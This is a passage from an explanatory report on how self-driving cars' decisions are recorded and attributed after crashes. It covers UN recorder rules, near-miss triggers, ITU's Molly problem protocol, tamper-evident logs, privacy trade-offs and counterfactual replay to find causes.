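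The recorder can also show whether the ADS or a person was driving. Chen and Hynd list this among its main uses because, if the ADS was in control, the manufacturer or its British equivalent would be liable instead of the person on board. But recording only whether the system was on at the moment of impact could be badly misleading. In Tempe, such a record would have shown Uber's system as off, because the operator took the wheel just before the impact. An investigator needs to know when control changed and have data from the seconds before the change.

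The regulation is not yet precise enough about handovers to make that easy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, several countries and the safety group ETSC pointed out in September 2026 that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They also want the ADS to reduce its control gradually as the person takes over. That is probably safer than releasing control all at once, but both would briefly be controlling the car, and a timestamp alone would not be enough to divide the responsibility between them.

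The data may be stored in the car or elsewhere, but they must be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, according to draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. The car's display must also show when the ADS was activated and deactivated, though privacy rules may restrict access to the exact times. A public standard is a big improvement on the Benavides case, where the families needed a hacker to read Tesla's computer. However, it doesn't determine who may see the data. Chen and Hynd write of access for "authorised parties", and an injured person may still need a court order to become one. If the only copy is on the manufacturer's servers, that person also depends on the manufacturer to preserve it.

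### The dispute over near misses

A recorder triggered only by a collision does not capture near misses. The European Commission proposed an additional trigger based on time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they approach each other. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.

The carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA issued a position on the trigger on 31 October 2025, and the Commission proposed a definition five days later. SAE International, the standards body, then suggested thresholds, and the Commission submitted two more proposals in December, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Britain had already submitted a paper on near misses in January. By March 2026, the drafting group had moved near misses to the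 second phase of its work, noting that it still had to clarify the concepts and what recording such events would contribute to safety.

Such a trigger is difficult to define. If the threshold is too high, the car saves a recording whenever it brakes normally for a queue, and if it is too low, the car fails to record dangerous moments. The trigger also has to account for the direction of travel. Two cars approaching each other in opposite lanes, each doing 13 metres per second and 40 metres apart, will pass safely, but a calculation based only on their speeds and the straight-line distance between them gives a time to collision of about 1.5 seconds.

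This may be why one of the Commission's December proposals combined a straight-line ("Euclidean") time to collision with a predicted one. Prediction would remove most of these false triggers, but if the ADS itself made the predictions, its mistakes would also affect the recorder, as with the wrong predictions Uber's system made in Tempe.

The Commission has since presented tests of simple measures of distance and time on a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832. Those scores are good, but telling crashes from normal driving is easier than identifying the near misses worth saving. Over millions of kilometres of uneventful driving, even a good measure would produce many false triggers. They would do little harm,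 though, because a false trigger only uses storage. Neither form of the trigger would record a car that passes a school bus illegally without nearly hitting anyone.

### What the recorder leaves unexplained

None of the fields in these summaries records why the ADS acted as it did. Chen and Hynd write that the time series should answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", which fairly describes its limits. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown that the car detected something early and did not brake, but not which software rules caused the failure.

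Chen and Hynd's team suggests that investigators could get closer to a cause by comparing what the car did with what the ADS was supposed to do and with the claims in its safety case. If the safety case states that the car waits for a school bus until the stop arms fold back, and the recording shows it driving off earlier, the investigator knows which claim failed. To find out why, someone would still have to examine the software or rerun the episode with changed inputs, and 14 seconds of images are not enough for that.

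In September 2026, the same group of countries and ETSC proposed an amendment on handovers. If the ADS breaks off a handover, it would have to tell the user promptly that it has done so and why, for example because the user was not paying attention. This is useful to a driver but covers only one narrow decision.

End-to-end models widen the gap, since they may have no list of detected objects to record. The Commission submitted a proposal on end-to-end systems to the recorder group in March 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised the subject again in October 2026 and listed three concerns: there is limited insight into how these systems decide, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and root causes are hard to find after an accident. Japan proposed that the drafters first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider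 amendments.

The Netherlands prefers to regulate how companies manage artificial intelligence, from training data to monitoring in operation. This would save much work by avoiding special tests for each product and a new approval for every updated model. However, an investigator would learn how carefully the company had trained the network, but not why the car hit someone.

A new working group has taken over the ADS rules, including those for the recorder. It decides by consensus and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be technology-neutral. A requirement that applies only to end-to-end models may be hard to reconcile with that neutrality. The group also covers remote assistance, and a British paper for it raises the question of what the ADS should do when expected remote support does not come, as in San Francisco's power cut.

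Britain has also looked at approving an ADS separately from the car it goes into. A supplier could then have its system assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. But the British paper warns that the companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. After a crash, the carmaker might have the recording but need the supplier's knowledge to interpret it.

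### Europe, Britain, China and the United States

The European Union had rules for fully automated vehicles four years before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires approval of the ADS before sale. Besides setting tests, it requires the manufacturer to document the absence of unreasonable safety risks and maintain a safety management system, so the UN approach was not new to Europe. A 2026 amendment added requirements for automated valet parking.

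The EU's AI Act leaves most of this to vehicle law. Its duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to cars, though the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, such as a refusal of credit, but not of a car's decision to brake.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorized company answerable for how a car drives itself. Chen and Hynd describe the recorder as groundwork for future investigations, which will depend on regulations the government was still completing. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without establishing blame or liability. This arrangement resembles the NTSB's and gives engineers a reason to speak openly. An injured person still needs a separate way to get evidence about fault, so rules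 on access to the recorder's data matter just as much in Britain.

The British safety standard uses almost the same words as the UN's. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents found all three too low. In June 2026, the UK Government (2026) consulted on the principles that will put the standard into practice, including how to identify careful and competent behaviour. If the government defines this behaviour concretely, for example near schools, British assessors will have a more specific standard to apply than the UN's general concept.

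China's mandatory standard for the recorder, GB 44497-2024, took effect in January 2026. The country is also preparing national rules for ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told the UN drafters that these rules build on the draft GTR but have additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that meets the UN rules may therefore have to meet further requirements before it can sell the same car in China.

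The United States supported the GTR, but that doesn't require it to adopt the recorder or the safety case. NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance from 2017, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The new guidance will also be voluntary, with planned chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and the recording of data. NHTSA will take comments on it until at least 31 July 2027, six months after Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect. The agency is also seeking to renew its crash reporting for three years, with lighter requirements.

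## Proposals for recording and attributing decisions

The UN's data recorder saves images only around set events, so a car that hits someone without detecting the impact might save none. The Molly problem concerns such a case, in which an empty car hits a girl and nobody sees it. It came from a focus group run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* presents it as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which a car that cannot avoid a crash must choose whom to hit. The Molly problem concerns what the car should do after a crash and what it should be able to report. In a presentation to the UN's vehicle regulators, ITU (2020) used the case to suggest that crash recorders should collect more data.

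### What people expect a car to report

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which Balcombe (2022) quotes in *AGI Road Safety*, would require a human driver in Molly's case to stop, notify the police if someone was hurt, and try to preserve traces that could help determine responsibility. Balcombe, who chaired the focus group, asks which traces a self-driving car should leave. The group put this question to the public in October 2020. The table compares the answers with the data format the group later designed.

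| What the car should be able to report | Share who expect it (%) | Where the format would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place of the collision | 99 | Timestamp and coordinates |
| Speed at the collision | 98 | Speed |
| Whether and when it detected Molly | 96 | Her position and the time of measurement |
| Whether it detected her as a human | 91 | Class of object (optional) |
| When it identified the risk of a collision | 93 | Collision-risk code (optional) |
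| Whether it took action to avoid her | 98 | Acceleration; brake and steering data (optional) |

Eighty-eight percent of respondents also expected similar reports on near misses, and 73 percent would ban driving software that could not provide such information. ITU invited the public to take the survey on its website, so people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer. The published questions do not mention cost or privacy, which makes it easy to agree that a car should record everything.

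The group's report on ethics and law, ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), describes a separate survey that did ask about money. People preferred cars that stop, call the police and record the scene after a crash, but were less willing to pay for the equipment. ITU suggests regulation might be needed because the market alone may not provide this equipment.

The same report also concludes that if people care so much about what happens after a crash, the software should avoid manoeuvres that could cause a collision it would fail to detect. Taken literally, this could lead a car to take a slightly more dangerous path because its sensors cover that side better. Improving the sensors would be safer.

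### A common format for what the car detected

ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022) specifies a standard data format that any safety monitor can read. The car translates its world model, its internal picture of itself and the road users around it, into this format. The monitor can run on the car's computer, elsewhere in the car or in a data center. Most of the fields come from European standards that let vehicles exchange information about traffic.

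The format includes the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, size and path curvature. For each nearby road user, it can hold an identifier, position, velocity, acceleration, size, class and detection confidence. The classes distinguish wheelchair users from cyclists, and farm animals from wild ones.

However, the format requires only the time of measurement and two position coordinates for another road user. The identifier and the class are optional because some cars have more detailed world models than others. A company could therefore follow the format without reporting whether its car recognized Molly as a human, or which measurements of her belong together.

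Balcombe (2023), in *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)*, wants the data to help answer whether the software understood the situation, whether it understood the hazard, whether it carried out the right action, and whether its behaviour put anyone in danger. The format suits the last of these questions best. It has no field for the car's planned path or for the paths it predicted for other road users. In Tempe, it could have shown that Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg, but not that the software predicted she would stay out of the way or that it suppressed braking for one second.

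### Detecting a near miss

The format includes a true-or-false safe-distance indicator. It turns false when the monitor detects, with at least 90 percent confidence, that another road user is too close in all three directions at once (to the side, along the road and vertically).

Suppose the minimum distances are 1 metre to the side, 20 metres along the road and 3 metres vertically (these values are invented, because ITU does not set any). The indicator stays true when a pedestrian is on the pavement, 12 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the side. If she steps into the road and is half a metre to the side, it turns false. A person on a footbridge 6 metres above the car does not affect it.

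The confidence requirement prevents many false alarms, but it also keeps the indicator at "safe" when the car is unsure. In San Francisco, Cruise's software was losing track of the woman just before the robotaxi hit her, so her uncertain position might not have changed the indicator.

ITU leaves the choice of distances and other measures to future standards. One option for the distance along the road is Mobileye's formula for a safe gap, which accounts for speed and braking. The British research organization TRL does recommend trigger thresholds, and the data to keep for each one, in its *Minimum Dataset Specification*, but it wants wider consultation before they are settled. The UN drafters have had the same difficulty settling on thresholds for near misses.

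ITU designed the protocol to examine driving afterwards, not to prevent crashes. But the specification allows the driving software to receive near-miss alerts and use them, for example when deciding whether to stop.

A more basic problem is that the monitor relies on the car's own perception. If the car never detected Molly, its world model would not include her or the unsafe distance, and might not include the collision. ITU notes that even the operator in Uber's test car might not have noticed a less severe impact. An independent impact sensor or roadside cameras could help.

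ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), a companion report with the same main title, describes three demonstration projects: a London project that combined roadside and onboard detection, a Dutch project on driverless buses, and a test vehicle that researchers drove on a track and on public roads in Singapore. These projects were much smaller in scale than monitoring thousands of robotaxis would be.

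The focus group closed in September 2022 and passed its work to one of ITU's permanent study groups, according to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*. The specification is only informative. ITU's work programme entry, last updated in September 2024, listed a formal recommendation based on the specification as still under study, with a target of 2025.

### Recording decisions and their reasons

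In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status. They argued that without one, investigators would struggle to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident.

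Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft standard in 2022 for a device that records a robot's sensor data, motor commands and control decisions. But the standard is for social robots, which move slowly and produce far less data than a car. Adapting it to a robotaxi would mean deciding what counts as a decision, which is hard when the car uses an end-to-end model that outputs only a path.

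Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. It defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, separately for groups such as users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in court. At level 1, users get basic information about how the system works. At level 3, they can ask why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. For investigators, the higher levels require fuller records.

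Separate levels make sense because a car can be transparent to one group and opaque to another. A robotaxi with a helpful voice but no accessible log might score well for passengers and badly for investigators. A regulator or buyer can use the standard to demand a particular level, but it does not specify which level a self-driving car needs. The information is also supposed to be honest, and checking that a stated reason is the real one would take experiments like those on Alpamayo.

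### Showing that nobody has changed the log

An injured person may distrust a log that has been in the operator's hands since the crash. Tamper-evident logs address this with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint:

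fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose an operator changes "pedestrian" to "other" in an entry from five seconds before a crash. That entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The operator could hide the edit by recalculating the whole chain, so the car must regularly send its latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or insurer. The recalculated chain would not match that copy.

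Proving that one entry belongs to a long log can require a lot of data if the fingerprints are linked in a simple chain. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) arranged them in a tree instead. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 kilobytes for a proof that might take 800 megabytes with a chain. Cebe and colleagues (2018) proposed *Block4Forensic*, a scheme for connected cars in which carmakers, insurers and the authorities share a ledger of fingerprints while the detailed data are stored elsewhere.

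An outside copy of the fingerprints would have helped in only some of the earlier cases. In Tempe, it would have shown whether anyone had edited Uber's logged object classifications and predicted paths after the crash. In the Benavides case, it could have proved that Tesla's snapshot existed, but nobody can rebuild a missing file from its fingerprint. It would have made no difference to Cruise's incomplete report, because Cruise had the right data but left the dragging out of the text.

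A tamper-evident log also preserves the software's mistakes. If the software records a pedestrian as a plastic bag, the log's fingerprint proves only that the entry has not been changed since.

### Storage and privacy

Logging detected objects takes far less space than logging video. A car that tracked 50 road users and recorded 100 bytes for each, ten times a second, would produce 180 megabytes an hour. Eight cameras at 5 megabits a second each would produce 18 gigabytes an hour, a hundred times as much. For 3,000 cars driving 15 hours a day, the object logs would total about 8 terabytes a day and the video about 810.

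ITU chose the smaller option to save storage and bandwidth, but it leaves an investigator unable to check whether the car perceived its surroundings correctly. If Molly is missing from the list of objects, only the images or other raw sensor data can show whether she was visible. A sensible compromise would be to keep the object list for weeks and the images for a shorter time, unless a trigger or a complaint preserves them. The images would have to be kept long enough for someone to find Molly and request them.

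Recording also affects the privacy of people who never chose to ride in the car. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Data Privacy* notes that the data can include personal information about passengers, other vehicles and any road user within sensor range. An object list without faces is less intrusive than video, but a long record of a car's movements can still reveal where its passengers live. Tree-shaped logs limit disclosure by letting an operator hand over the seconds around a crash, and prove that they are genuine, without revealing the rest of the day's data.

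| Proposal | What it would add to the UN recorder | How far it has got | Storage | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU protocol | Continuous object data and near misses | Three demonstration projects | About 180 MB an hour in the example | Movements of the car and people nearby |
| Ethical black box | Internal status and control decisions | Draft standard for social robots | High if it keeps raw sensor data | High if it keeps images or sound |
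| IEEE 7001 | No data; levels of transparency to aim for | Published standard | Depends on the level | Depends on the level |
| Tamper-evident log | Proof that nobody has altered the data | Working prototypes for computer logs | About 1 MB an hour at ten entries a second | Low for the fingerprints alone |

### Changing one thing and replaying the crash

Even a complete and trustworthy log does not by itself show what caused a crash. Causal attribution traces an outcome to a component, person or condition without which it would not have happened. An engineer tests a possible cause by replaying the log with only that element changed and checking whether the crash still happens. Lawyers use a similar "but for" test, asking whether an injury would have occurred but for someone's mistake.

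Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s². Its perception software takes 0.6 seconds to detect the obstacle, and its planner takes another 0.4 seconds to order the stop. The impact speed follows from the distance left for braking:

(impact speed)² = 15² − 2 × 7 × (30 − 15 × delay)

With a delay of 1 second, the car covers 15 metres before it brakes and has 15 metres left. The right-hand side is 225 − 210 = 15, so the car hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s. A negative result would mean that it stops in time. The table shows what happens when an engineer changes one thing at a time.

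| Change | Delay (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Hits at 3.9 m/s |
| Perception delay removed | 0.4 | Stops 7.9 m short |
| Planning delay removed | 0.6 | Stops 4.9 m short |
| Car approaches at 14.5 m/s | 1.0 | Stops 0.5 m short |
| Car brakes at 7.6 m/s² | 1.0 | Stops 0.2 m short |

Removing either delay would have prevented the crash, so both are causes. By the same test, the speed and the brakes are also causes. No software reacts instantly, but shortening either delay by 0.08 seconds would have prevented the crash.

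The log is not enough to determine how to divide the blame, because two correct calculations give different results. Perception accounted for 60 percent of the lost time, which suggests a 60 to 40 split if blame is based on share of the delay. But neither delay would have caused the crash without the other, which suggests an equal split if blame is based on whether each delay was necessary for the crash.

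Deciding which component was at fault requires a standard for how each should have performed. When a car stopped too late, perception was at fault if the design allowed 0.5 seconds for perception and 0.4 for planning, but the planner was at fault if the design allowed 0.6 and 0.3. The car would have stopped in time if it had met either set of limits. The manufacturer should put these limits in its safety case before any crash, because a company that sets them afterwards can choose which supplier to blame.

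Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If the obstacle had been only 20 metres away, the car would have hit it at 12.4 m/s. Removing only the perception delay would have reduced the impact speed to 5.4 m/s, and removing only the planning delay would have reduced it to 8.4 m/s. Without both delays, the car would have stopped in time. An engineer who removed one delay at a time and checked only whether the car hit the obstacle would conclude that neither delay caused the collision. Engineers therefore have to test combinations of changes, and they should record the impact speed as well as whether the car hits.

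Cruise's crash had the same structure as the first version of the example. Correcting either the woman's recorded position or the map would probably have prevented the dragging, so a replay alone would not identify the first error as the root cause, as Exponent did. If Uber had tested each software change separately in its replay of the Tempe crash, it would have learned which changes could have prevented the death on their own.

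### Software that looks for causes

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* describes a tool that automates this kind of test. The tool replaces one component of a modular system with an idealized version, such as perception that makes no mistakes, and reruns the simulation. If the violation disappears, it searches that component's output messages for the one responsible. In tests on real bugs and deliberately inserted faults, it identified the right component every time and the right message in more than 98 percent of cases.

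Those results are excellent, but the simulator makes the task easier because it contains the true position of every object. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct those positions from the sensors, which may themselves have failed. A test with one inserted fault also has only one right answer, whereas in the worked example the car had two delays and both were causes.

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built *ACAV*, a tool that analyses accident recordings instead of replacing components. It discards the parts of a recording unrelated to the accident, then looks for the events that led to it. In simulation tests on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, it found causal events in 94 percent of 110 accident recordings. On a further 1,206 recordings from versions of Apollo with inserted faults, it was right for 96 percent of accidents triggered by prediction errors and 86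 percent of those triggered by planning errors.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to explain ordinary decisions as well. Its method goes back to a moment before the car acted and simulates many ways the surrounding traffic could have developed. It then checks which differences change the car's decision. If the car changes lanes in most simulations where the vehicle ahead slows down, but rarely in the others, the slowing vehicle is a likely cause. The method turns the result into a sentence for the passenger.

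The method identified the right causes in several simulated driving scenarios, even with many other vehicles present. In a user study, people rated its explanations about as highly as good human-written ones. These ratings show only that people like the explanations. The simulations make the explanations likely to be true, but their accuracy depends on how realistically the simulator predicts other drivers and on whether it runs the same planner as the car.

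*Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) describes a simpler method. A decision tree, a model made of readable yes-or-no rules, learns to predict the car's action from the scene, and software turns those rules into an explanation. The software can also state what would have had to be different for another action. The tree's prediction matched the car's action in 75 percent of the test cases. Even when the two match, the explanation describes the tree's rules, which may differ from the car's.

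The wording of the result matters too. In *Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze describe an experiment in which one group heard why a car had not done something else, while others heard only why it did what it did, or what it was doing. The first group did best on questions about the driving in every type of event except near misses. An investigator could explain the result of a replay in the same way, for example "the car did not stop in time because its planner took 0.4 seconds".

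### Replaying an end-to-end model

The worked example depends on a boundary between perception and planning. An end-to-end model may take one second to react without having separate stages that take 0.6 and 0.4 seconds. An engineer can show that a faster reaction would have prevented the crash, but cannot test the effect of perfect perception by replacing that stage if the model has no separate perception stage.

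The engineer can still change the input, as Manalu and colleagues did, for example by removing a parked van from the images. But replaying a crash takes more than one edited frame. If the car brakes half a second earlier, every later image must show the street from a different position. The recording contains no such images, so software has to generate them, and the model may react to flaws in them.

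Some models also give different answers to the same input. Alpamayo starts each plan from random values, so an investigator can reproduce the exact decision only if the car recorded those values. Otherwise, they have to run the episode many times. Suppose the car crashes in 90 of 100 runs with the original images and in 30 of 100 with the van removed. The van raised the risk, but nobody can be certain that it caused this particular crash. The operator must also have kept the exact version of the model, because a later one might not crash.

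### When other people would have reacted

Replaying a log is most reliable for the first moment after a change. The obstacle in the worked example does not move, but a pedestrian might stop when she sees the car slow down, or hurry across because she thinks it is letting her go. A driver following closely might hit the car from behind. If everyone in the replay repeats their recorded movements, the result can be wrong even when the simulation of the car is perfect. Waymo's comparison with a model driver in Santa Monica has this weakness if it assumes that the girl would have run the same way whatever the car did.

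An investigator can deal with this by trying a range of reactions from the pedestrian. If the car avoids her whether she stops, continues or speeds up, the conclusion is fairly secure. If it avoids her only when she stops, the report should include that condition.

On East Oltorf Street in Austin, Waymo's car would presumably have kept waiting for the school bus if the remote agent had answered correctly, and a log could support that conclusion. It is much less certain that the human driver behind the car would also have waited, since four others had already passed the bus.
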